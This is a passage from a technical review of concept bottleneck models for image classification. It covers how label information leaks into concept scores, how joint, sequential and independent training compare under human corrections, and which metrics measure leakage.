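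With a different image network, a ResNet-18, the random layer reached 69% on birds. VLG-CBM reached 76%, and LF-CBM, an earlier method whose concepts come from a language model, reached 54%. The random layer probably did well because this network had already learned to tell bird species apart, so a few random mixtures of its features separate most of them. Training the concept layer without the label does little to prevent leakage if the features under it were trained with the label.

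Label information can also reach the concepts in VLG-CBM itself by another route. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to mark where concepts appear in the training images and trains the concept layer on those marks. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model's bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The model still came close to the 77% accuracy of a network without a bottleneck, using only one or two phrases per prediction.

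VLG-CBM's annotation procedure leaks class labels into the concepts because it looks for each concept only in images of the classes to which it has assigned that concept. If a random concept such as "bird pizza" is assigned to one species, every positive example shows that species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the label. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did only slightly better than random ones when predictions used few concepts.

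De Santis and colleagues also built a model whose concepts describe features that the image network had already learned. With three to five concepts per prediction, the model clearly outperformed a version that used random words. With ten or more, the advantage disappeared. The random-word version scored well above chance regardless of the number of concepts. A low limit on the number of concepts therefore makes performance depend more on what the concepts mean, but does not stop the leakage.

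Other tests broadly agree, though the size of the problem varies with the data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but scored 92% on the paper's leakage measure on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), learned concept layers were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size, so high task accuracy is very weak evidence that the concept names mean anything.

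### What rounding removes

Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage solely to soft concepts and conclude that rounding prevents it completely. But rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In one of their datasets, the concept is impossible to determine whenever the label is 0, so a score near 0.5 is a good sign of label 0, and rounding removes that information.

Lockhart and colleagues' remedy uses Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction. The concept predictor processes the same input many times, each time with different units switched off. Lockhart and colleagues round each result to yes or no and pass on the share of "yes" results. The table compares the task accuracy of this method and three alternatives.

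| Dataset | Plain scores | Rounded scores | Average of unrounded scores under dropout | Share of "yes" votes under dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, useless concept | 85.6% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even, concept digits missing | 67.3% | 50.5% | 64.9% | 50.2% |
| Concept undecidable when the label is 0 | 99.7% | 51.9% | 99.3% | 95.2% |

Averaging the votes brings accuracy down to chance in the first two rows, where anything above chance would be leakage, and keeps most of the useful uncertainty in the third. Voting works because the votes are unanimous for an input far from the boundary, whatever its exact distance. Averaging unrounded scores does not work, because each score still varies with distance. Close to the boundary, the share of votes also changes gradually, so voting reduces leakage but does not rule it out.

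Whether the third row shows leakage depends on the definition. The true concept there carries almost no information about the label, so by the mutual-information definition the 95.2% is mostly task leakage. Lockhart and colleagues count it as a success because the score reflects real uncertainty about the concept.

### Whether yes/no concepts can leak

Parisini and colleagues call a model "hard" only if it combines yes/no concepts with independent training, and they hold that such models cannot leak by definition. The label predictor is trained only on true concept values, so it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the predicted ones, and rounding removes the decimals that could carry that information. In their tests on several datasets, the leakage scores of hard models did not differ significantly from zero.

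Mahinpei and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their random concepts, and warn that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. The arithmetic supports this, since k yes/no values can form 2^k patterns. Eight values are enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own pattern, and the usual bird models have 112. In the bird test of Saralajew and colleagues, a probe that predicted the species from concept scores was 72.6% accurate after the scores were rounded, no worse than before, although the scores came from training on the species-level concepts alone. Classifiers that received the annotators' concepts for each photograph reached only 37.5%.

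Much of the disagreement comes from how each side defines the true concepts. The species-level list already identifies the species, so compared with that list, the 112 predicted values together can't add any information about it. Compared with what an annotator saw in the photograph, the same yes/no values carry far more information about the species than they should. The second comparison is closer to what a person expects from a unit named "red wing", though the 37.5% figure comes from one annotator per photograph, and a network may detect features that the annotator missed.

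The two sides also measure different quantities. Parisini and colleagues compare I(Ĉᵢ;Y) with I(Cᵢ;Y) for one concept at a time and average the excess, whereas a probe takes all the concepts as input together. The difference can be large. If arthritis is severe exactly when two scores disagree, the two scores together determine the grade even though each may be uninformative alone. A probe is also trained on predicted concepts, as in sequential training, so it can use information that an independently trained label predictor would never use.

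Parisini and colleagues are right that the two parts of their hard models cannot develop a private code. But leakage can still be above zero by their own formula, because a concept predictor's errors can correlate with the label. In the first set of invented knees, the true presence of a spur gives the right severity for 80 of the 100. Suppose severe arthritis is easier to see in an x-ray than a spur, and a concept predictor trained only on spurs answers "yes" for exactly the severe knees. It is right about the spur in 80 cases, but its yes/no answer contains 1 bit of information about severity, while the true concept contains 0.28 bits. A label predictor that learned "spur means severe" from the true concepts will then grade all 100 knees correctly, although neither part was trained to cooperate with the other.

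## How do joint, sequential and independent training compare?

Concept scores can leak hidden information under all three training schemes, so the choice between them depends on how much each one leaks and how accurately it predicts. Joint training usually gives the most accurate predictions when nobody corrects the concepts, while independent training is usually the most accurate after a person has corrected them.

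### Accuracy without corrections

On the bird and knee data, Koh and colleagues trained all three kinds of model and a standard network with the same layers but no concept loss. The bird columns show the percentage of wrong answers and the knee columns show root mean square error, so lower is better in both.

| Model | Birds: label | Birds: concepts | Knees: label | Knees: concepts | Birds on new backgrounds: label | Birds on new backgrounds: concepts |
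|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 | 48.2% | 7.2% |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 | 62.7% | not measured |

The standard network has no concept units, so its concept errors are measured with linear probes, simple models trained to predict the concepts from the network's internal activations.

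On birds, the joint model's label error is 4.4 percentage points lower than the sequential model's, which closes about two thirds of the gap to the standard network. Both models pass logits to the label predictor, so the improvement comes mainly from the label loss. The joint model also has a slightly lower concept error, probably because the concept labels are species-level and a network can predict them by recognising the species. A low concept error here is therefore not evidence against leakage.

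The joint and sequential models tie on knee grading. Radiologists use these ten features when they grade a knee, so the label loss may add little. The independent model looks slightly worse, but its error varies by ±0.024 (two standard deviations) between random starts, so the difference could be chance.

It may seem odd that a bottleneck can beat a standard network that is free to use anything in the x-ray. Koh and colleagues give a partial explanation by analysing linear regression with d input features and k concepts. Let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. With a large training set, the excess errors, meaning the errors beyond what noise makes unavoidable, satisfy

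```
excess error of independent bottleneck       (k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²
--------------------------------------   ≤   -----------------
excess error of standard model                 σ_Y² + σ_C²
```

With 10 concepts, 100 input features and four times as much noise variance in the label as in the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.4 + 1)/5, or 0.28. So learning a few clean concepts first can take less data than learning a noisy label directly. This fits the knee results, where a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. On birds, the standard and joint models were more accurate than the sequential and independent models at every training set size.

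The last two columns of the table report a test of whether the models rely on the background. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto other scenes. Each species had its own kind of scene in training, such as forest paths for one species of cuckoo, and the pairings were reshuffled for the test. The standard network did much worse than the bottleneck models. Several species share each concept and appear against different scenes, so the background is a poor guide to any one concept. But the joint model lost its lead over the independent one. The label loss rewards using the background, so some of that lead may have come from doing so. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary concept set would not necessarily make a model more robust.

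### What happens when a person corrects the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with annotated ones. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model started with slightly higher error than the others but had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected.

The explanation is that a label predictor works best on the kind of input it was trained on. Suppose that a label simply equals a single concept, which has a variance of 1, and that the predicted score is the concept's true value plus an independent error, also with a variance of 1. A linear label predictor then behaves as follows:

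| Training of the label predictor | Weight it gives the score | Mean squared error on predicted scores | Mean squared error on corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sequential | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sequential label predictor learns to halve every score because half of the variance is error. It still halves corrected scores, even though they contain no error. The independent label predictor gives full weight to every score, which is right only for corrected scores. The effect would be weaker in practice if the concept predictor already moved its uncertain scores towards the average, because the label predictor would then have less to discount.

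Joint training can cause a worse mismatch. In the earlier invented example, every knee has a bone spur, but the joint model gives a spur score of 0.75 to mild cases and 0.95 to severe ones. The label predictor has a weight of 30 and a cut-off of 0.85. If a radiologist confirms the spur in a mild knee and sets the score to 1, the predicted probability of severe arthritis rises to σ(30 × 0.15), or 99%, so her accurate correction makes a correct grade wrong. Confirming the spur in every knee would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%.

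Correcting every concept made the joint knee model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse, which Koh and colleagues similarly attribute to its scores being less well aligned with the true concepts. Correction improved the joint model with λ = 1, so the concept weight λ can matter as much as the choice of training scheme.

Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer label predictor for knee grades with a single linear layer. Mismatch doesn't fully explain this, because it happened even in the independent model, which receives exactly the kind of input it was trained on once all concepts are corrected. Koh and colleagues don't explain the result. The grade may not be a linear function of the concepts, and errors in the predicted concepts may have hidden the poor fit.

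On birds, the percentile rule for correcting logits also causes a mismatch. After many corrections, almost every score for a bird is at the 5th or 95th percentile, a combination that few training photographs would produce. Koh and colleagues trained another joint model that passed probabilities to the label predictor instead of logits. Corrections then worked better, since 0 and 1 are the ends of the range the label predictor had learned from. But the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid, which turns logits into probabilities, makes training harder. It also makes a hidden code harder to use, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

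In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) also found that corrections generally helped independent models most. On SkinCon, a set of skin images annotated by dermatologists, correcting concepts raised the average error of sequential and joint models, regardless of the order in which concepts were corrected. Passing on probabilities did not prevent this. They suspect that the limited concept list contributes and that leakage may be involved. Correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on bird images but only to about 29% on skin images.

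The training scheme can also change which concepts an expert should check first. Shin and colleagues tested a rule that picks the concept whose correction should most reduce uncertainty about the label. On bird images, this rule did worse than random selection with sequential and joint models. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) found qualitatively similar results for other selection rules on independent and joint models, so a rule developed on one kind of model sometimes works on the other.

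Some harm from corrections has nothing to do with leakage. Shin and colleagues corrected concepts only for bird photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so nothing should have changed, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. The cause was a common practice of setting a concept to "absent" when that part of the bird is hidden. For example, a black tern with hidden wings is recorded as not having black wings.

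### Whether separately trained models share a hidden code

The species-level labels also make the bird task unusually easy to correct. One researcher made it harder by keeping the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, using 109 attributes and an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The approximate accuracies were:

| Scheme | With predicted concepts | With all concepts corrected |
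|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | 40–50% |

The joint model is by far the most accurate on predicted concepts, but its accuracy drops by 55 points when they are replaced with the true ones. Its label predictor evidently relied on something in the concept scores other than what the annotators had recorded. The sequential model also gets worse, but by much less. The independent model is almost useless on predicted concepts, which the researcher attributes to severe overfitting, but it is the most accurate on true ones.

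The researcher then swapped the label predictors of two joint models that differed only in the random starting weights of their later layers. This made almost no difference because the models had learned to encode hidden information in similar ways and at a similar speed.

The shared pretraining seems to explain much of this. Image networks trained from scratch did not share a code in the same way, but they were also much less accurate, so the difference may not be due to pretraining alone. The match also weakened as the difference between the two models' concept weights grew. These results help explain why, in the two swap experiments described earlier, accuracy fell to chance on drawings of shapes but barely changed on birds. How specific a code is to one model depends on the data, the starting network and the concept weight.

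A sequential model's label predictor was more accurate on the joint models' concept scores than on the scores it was trained on. So a label predictor can use at least some of the hidden information without being trained to decode it. For example, the joint concept predictor can predict red wings whenever a bird looks like a species that usually has them, and any label predictor that has learned to associate red wings with those species can use that prediction. Freezing the label predictor during training would therefore not prevent this kind of leakage.

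The extra information tended to go into concepts that are almost always absent or almost always present. The joint scores differed most from the sequential ones on these concepts, even though they should be the easiest to predict. Such concepts carry little information of their own, which leaves more room for other information.

The shared code still contains traces of the model that produced it. A small classifier could identify which of two identically configured models produced a set of scores with 82% accuracy, or 98% if the models used dropout. One attempted remedy was to train a label predictor on scores from several joint models at once. This gave the same trade-off between accuracy and correctability as ordinary joint training, perhaps because the label predictor could use these traces to distinguish the models and learn to interpret each one's scores separately. All these results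 come from one dataset and mostly one network design, so they show that a shared code is possible but not that it is typical.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares the schemes on birds, AwA2 (50 animal species) and aPY (32 varied classes of object). The table gives task accuracy for ordinary models, without the paper's proposed method.

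| Scheme and form of concepts | Birds | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, soft | 70.8% | 87.6% | 79.7% |
| Sequential, soft | 64.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Independent, soft | 63.9% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| Joint, hard | 65.0% | 85.3% | not reported |
| Independent, hard | 64.4% | 83.6% | not reported |

The ranking from 2020 holds on birds, where joint training leads by almost seven points with soft concepts. With hard (rounded) concepts, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points. All five bird models have the same concept accuracy, 95.6%, so most of the joint model's advantage must come from information in the concept scores that rounding removes. On AwA2, the lead with soft concepts is smaller, but rounding reduces it less, from 2.4 points to 1.7. On aPY, the difference is within the variation between runs.

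Training length matters more than most of these differences. When Galliamov and colleagues trained the soft joint bird model for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, its task accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, while its concept accuracy only went from 95.6% to 95.7%. We can therefore learn little about the schemes by comparing papers with different training times.

The three schemes perform almost equally well in industrial inspection. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares them on MVTec AD, a set of images of normal and defective products. The AUC for detecting defects was 0.97 with joint training, 0.96 with independent training and 0.95 with sequential training, and the AUCs for the concepts were between 0.85 and 0.87. The results may be this close because a vision-language model annotated the concepts in each image after being given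 the product's status (normal or defective) and the type of defect. The annotations therefore probably contained most of the information in the label already, which left joint training little to add.

However, joint training is not always needed for good accuracy with few concepts. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) orders the bird concepts by usefulness and trains label predictors on nested sets of them, so that a user can choose how many to check. A sequential version reached 72.1% accuracy with 16 concepts and 73.8% with all 112, while an ordinary joint model with 16 concepts reached 65.8%. The designs differ in more than the training scheme, so this is weak evidence that sequential training is better.

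Independent training also kept its advantage under correction on birds. Espinosa Zarlenga found that every leaky model he tested with all 112 concepts improved when corrected, but those that had not improved with a shorter concept list still gained less than the independent model. The trade-off is that the independent model is less accurate when the concept list is incomplete.

### Choosing a scheme

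Joint training suits a system whose predictions will mostly go uncorrected and for which a few points of accuracy matter more than faithful concepts. The user can no longer be sure that a score measures the concept it is named after, and may also lose the ability to correct it. Before relying on such a model, a developer should replace all the concepts with their true values on held-out data. If task accuracy falls, the label predictor depends on something other than the named concepts. This test misses leakage that does no harm under correction, but it takes little effort and catches the cases in which an expert's corrections would make predictions worse.

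If experts will check most of the concepts, independent training is the better choice. When radiologists at a hospital confirm every finding before the model grades a knee, the label predictor gets the same kind of input it learned from. It can also learn from old records that contain findings and grades but no images. However, accuracy is lower when no experts check the concepts, and the drop can be severe if the concept predictor makes many errors or the concept list leaves out something important.

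Sequential training makes sense when users usually won't correct the predicted concepts but the developer doesn't want the label to shape them. Zhang and colleagues choose it for this reason, as a compromise that avoids the train-test mismatch and reduces leakage. Several label predictors can also share one concept predictor, since none of them alters it. On bird classification, though, sequential training has been about as inaccurate as independent training and harder to correct, so the compromise is not always a good one.

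A developer can also move gradually between joint and independent training by adding Espinosa Zarlenga's second label loss, which is computed on true concepts, to joint training with any weight. As that weight grows without bound, training an ordinary bottleneck model this way approaches independent training. At moderate weights, the label predictor trains on both predicted and corrected concepts, so both are familiar inputs when the model is used.

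## How is leakage measured, and what makes it worse?

Replacing every predicted concept with its true value is a quick check for leakage. Parisini and colleagues turn the result into a number, the intervention score:

```
S_int  =  task accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts
          −  task accuracy of the tested model's label predictor
```

Both label predictors receive true concepts in the test, so the first term accounts for information missing from the concept list. If a predictor trained on true concepts is right 80% of the time, a model that also reaches 80% scores 0.

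### Why accuracy cannot reveal leakage

Parisini and colleagues chose pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy and compared their intervention scores. In the toy dataset, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers. The other two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes, contain computer-drawn images.

| Data | Form of concepts and λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
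| Toy data | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Toy data | logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

Concept accuracy and label accuracy cannot reveal a code hidden in the concept scores if it leaves every score on the correct side of 0.5 and helps the model get the label right. The surplus-accuracy measure in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* is zero for both of the 3dshapes models described earlier, since neither can be more than 100% accurate.

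The intervention score doesn't identify which concepts leak or what they leak, and Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that a good result doesn't rule leakage out. A bad result doesn't always mean leakage either, though they hold that it does. In the earlier example, the sequential label predictor that halved every score did worse than an ideal predictor on corrected concepts, without any hidden information.

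### Scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage directly with two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that a concept score contains about the label, as a share of the label's entropy. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) is the extra overlap between two concept scores.

```
CTL_i   =  max( 0,  [ I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) ] / H(y) )

ICL_ij  =  max( 0,  I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j))
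                    −  I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)) )
```

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. Take two concepts that behave like fair coins and a label that is 1 if either is present, so y = c₁ OR c₂. Suppose the model gives these invented scores:

| c₁ | c₂ | Label | Score for c₁ | Score for c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
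| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The label is 1 in three of the four cases, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If c₁ is 1, the label is certain. If c₁ is 0, the label depends on the other coin, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the true concept carries 0.311 bits about the label. The score for c₁ carries all 0.811 bits because only the value 0.05 occurs with label 0. Its CTL is 0.5/0.811, or about 0.62, although every score rounds to the right answer.

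The ICL is also high. The two coins share no information, but each concept score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the two scores share 1 bit, so the ICL is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A score of 0.25 for c₁ means "absent, but the label is 1", which is possible only if c₂ is present. A concept score that leaks information about the label can thus also leak information about other concepts, and the two leakage measures often rise together.

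CTL can be above zero without any hidden information. Suppose half the knees in a dataset have severe arthritis, and bone spurs and severe arthritis are either both present or both absent in 90% of knees. If annotators mislabel spurs in a random 10% of knees, their labels match severity in only 82%. The labels then carry 0.32 bits about severity, while the spurs themselves carry 0.53, so a network that detected spurs perfectly would have a CTL of 0.21. CTL can also miss hidden information. If a score loses 0.2 bits about severity by detecting its concept badly and gains 0.2 bits from elsewhere, its CTL is zero.

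Leakage is also harder to measure with continuous scores, because their entropy depends on their spread and can be negative. For example, a score spread evenly between 0.95 and 1 has an entropy of −4.3 bits. Parisini and colleagues estimate entropy and mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, so an ICL value depends on the estimator as well as the model.

The formula can differ too. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) subtracts the true overlap before dividing by the entropies, whereas Parisini and colleagues divide first. If two evenly split concepts share 0.28 bits, and their scores share 0.5 bits and have an entropy of 1.5 bits each, the ICL is 0.05 when dividing first and 0.15 when subtracting first.

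Comparisons within one study are safer. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if one of its two scores, CTL or ICL, is clearly higher and the other is at least comparable. If the scores disagree, the comparison is inconclusive. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the scores this way on groups of models trained to give different concept predictions, which might have encouraged them to leak. On animal photographs, these models had a mean CTL of 0.157, against 0.184 for the baseline, and their ICL was also slightly lower. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, CTL barely differed between models, so any conclusion about which leaked more had to be based on ICL.

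### The older impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, had already proposed two scores based on small probe networks. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), a probe predicts the true value of concept j from the score for concept i, and another predicts it from the true value of concept i. The OIS combines the differences in AUC over all k² pairs:

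```
OIS  =  (2/k) √( Σ_ij [ AUC(ĉ_i → c_j) − AUC(c_i → c_j) ]² )
```

To test the OIS, they made 3,000 sets of five mildly correlated concepts and set the scores directly. The pure scores were random numbers between 0.95 and 1 for "yes" and between 0 and 0.05 for "no". For the impure scores, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so any one score was enough to work out all five concepts. The OIS was 4.7% for the pure scores and 22.6% for the impure ones. Standard measures from disentanglement research, which aims to give each factor in the data its own unit, barely differed between the two.

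The OIS separated the two sets, but 22.6% is low for scores that each contain full information about every concept. The true concepts predict one another with an AUC of about 0.58. Probes that decoded every band would have raised this by 0.42, to 1, in 20 of the 25 pairs, giving an OIS of about 75%. The probes evidently missed most of the encoded information, which is worrying because a joint model can also hide information in narrow bands.

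Parisini and colleagues found two further problems with the OIS. Repeated measurements of the same model varied widely because each measurement requires training new probes. The OIS was also well above zero for models with hard concepts and independent training, and often as high as for models with substantial leakage. This may be partly because the formula squares the differences, so a score with too little information raises the OIS just as one with too much does.

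The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information spread over several scores. For each concept, it sets aside the scores that correlate with it above a threshold and trains a probe to predict the concept from the rest. It then averages the probe's AUC over thresholds from 0 to 1. An NIS of 0.5 means that the remaining scores are useless, and 1 means that they predict every concept perfectly.

The NIS has no baseline from the true concepts, so concepts that naturally occur together raise it. At high thresholds, "the rest" can also include the concept's own score, which raises the NIS further. This probably helps explain why Parisini and colleagues found a high NIS even in their hard models. In their paired comparisons, the NIS also seemed to fall as leakage rose. Both impurity scores are still in use, and Galliamov and colleagues relied on them in 2026 to judge a method for reducing leakage.

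### How well the scores predict failed corrections

Parisini and colleagues trained dozens of models per dataset with different concept weights, using either probabilities or logits. They correlated each leakage score with the intervention score; a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match. HAM10K is a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts and a benign or malignant label.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
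|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Toy data, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
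| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL does better than OIS on all eight datasets, though only slightly on 3dshapes with independent concepts. ICL does better than OIS on five. CTL's advantage is clearest on real photographs, where its correlation with the intervention score is 0.72 for birds, compared with 0.44 for OIS, and 0.49 for skin lesions, compared with −0.06 for OIS. A correlation of 0.49 still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that score.

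The comparison makes every measure look somewhat better than it is. The concept weights ranged over factors of 1,000 or more, and any quantity that falls steadily as λ rises would correlate with the intervention score. Comparing many models with the same λ would be a harder test. The two toy models in the first table also share the same λ, which is 5, and CTL and ICL identified the leakier one.

### Information spread over several concepts

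CTL and ICL can miss information that is spread thinly across many scores. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, the true concepts are unrelated to it, and each of 112 scores contains a hint about the label that is right 55% of the time, with independent errors. Each hint carries 0.007 bits, so the average CTL is 0.007, and the ICL is even closer to zero. But a majority vote of the hints predicts the label with about 86% accuracy.

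Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by treating all the concepts together:

```
leakage  =  I(y; ĉ | c)  =  H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)
```

Leakage is the information that a model's concept scores add about the label beyond what the true concepts provide. Researchers can estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts plus the scores. The estimate is how much lower the second classifier's average log loss is on new data.

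Makonnen and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which some input features determined the concepts and others leaked into the scores. The estimate fell, as it should, when they moved features from the second group to the first. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable estimates. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. This happens when the additional inputs make a classifier's predictions worse. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, the estimate fell as λ rose, but they did not test real data.

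The joint measure also misses leakage when the concept list is complete. In the OR example, the true concepts determine the label, so H(y | c) is zero and the scores cannot provide any more information about it. The joint measure is therefore zero, even though the CTL is 0.62. It would also be zero for both 3dshapes models, although one of them loses two thirds of its accuracy when given true concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) has a similar limitation because it defines task leakage by I(Y;X|C) > 0. This is the condition for an incomplete concept set, so it describes the data rather than what a particular model has learned.

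A developer therefore needs both kinds of score, because the joint measure can detect scattered information that the concept list lacks, while CTL and ICL can detect a code that repeats information from other concepts.

### Information a model contains but doesn't use

All these metrics measure what information the concept scores contain, but a label predictor may not use that information. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) show the difference between containing and using information with a benchmark in *Measuring What Matters*. They generate pictures of fictional robots, for which they know every concept and the rule for the label, and train four kinds of model to tell two types of robot apart: an ordinary concept bottleneck; a concept embedding model; a probabilistic model, which represents each concept by a random vector; and an energy-based model, which scores how well an image,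 its concepts and a label fit together.

They also rounded some of each model's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's answer about any concept, so a loss of accuracy means that the model relied on something other than those answers. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the robots with rounded scores.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
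|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either score because it predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept. Its concept scores therefore don't explain its predictions. The ordinary bottleneck has a higher CTL, but its label predictor learned from true concepts and loses no accuracy when the concept scores are rounded. Someone who compared only CTL would trust the wrong model. The leakage scores come from a single training run, but this contrast follows from how the two models work.

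Rounding removes legitimate uncertainty as well as leaked information, so the rounding test does not measure leakage alone. For example, a score of 0.55 becomes a firm "yes". Skirzyński and colleagues also selected the robots whose predictions were most likely to change. Their results for concepts written by a language model are more informative. Using the model's own rounded answers lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and so did using the true values. On 25 species from the bird data, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with automatically labelled concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%, though this too was a single run.

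### How the network organises its features

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, examine the filters that detect visual patterns before the concept layer. They sort the filters into 16 groups by similarity of activity and calculate two quantities. Group coherence is high if the filters in a group all correlate mainly with the same concept. Concept coverage is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept belong to one group. The concept integrity score is the square root of their product, so a high score requires both coherence and coverage.

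On birds, a concept embedding model had higher concept and task accuracy than an ordinary bottleneck but a lower integrity score, 0.36 against 0.50. When Huang and colleagues masked the background, it lost 49% of its task accuracy, and the ordinary bottleneck lost 45%. Integrity thus differs from accuracy, but they caution that it is not a direct measure of leakage. Each result comes from one training run, and the score depends heavily on the number of groups. For one model, it fell from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64, a larger gap than between any two models on the birds.

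Neither integrity nor the impurity scores show whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that OIS and NIS did not distinguish models that used distant, irrelevant features from models that did not.

### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to test four suspected causes of leakage. One was a low concept weight, λ, and leakage fell as they raised it.

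Another cause of leakage is a concept score that can hold more information than the annotation, such as a probability or logit when the annotation is only yes or no. At low λ, models using probabilities leaked about as much as models using logits. Raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models, and their lowest achievable leakage was higher.

When concepts are missing, a model can improve its task accuracy by using that spare room to carry the missing information. In the experiment with shorter concept lists, Parisini and colleagues kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 10 of the 18 skin concepts. A label predictor trained on the true values of the remaining concepts was about 84% accurate on both datasets, down from nearly 100%. Jointly trained models with a low λ kept almost the same task accuracy as with the full list, because leaked information compensated for the missing concepts.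 At high λ, their accuracy fell.

A model cannot always use leaked information about a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues left four of the ten robot foot shapes out of the training data and concept list. They then tested whether probes could use the concept embedding model's vectors to tell pointed from flat feet on robots with the omitted shapes. A probe trained on robots with those shapes was 99% accurate, but probes trained on robots with the familiar shapes were only 30% to 90% accurate. The vectors contained the missing information, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.

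The last cause is a label predictor of the wrong form. Developers often choose a linear one because its weights are easy to read, but it can't compute every label from the true concepts. If the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear predictor that receives true values gets at most three of the four cases right. A joint model can get around this by distorting the scores:

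| True concepts | Label | Scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0.30, 0.95 | 1.25 |
| yes, no | 1 | 0.95, 0.30 | 1.25 |
| yes, yes | 0 | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 |

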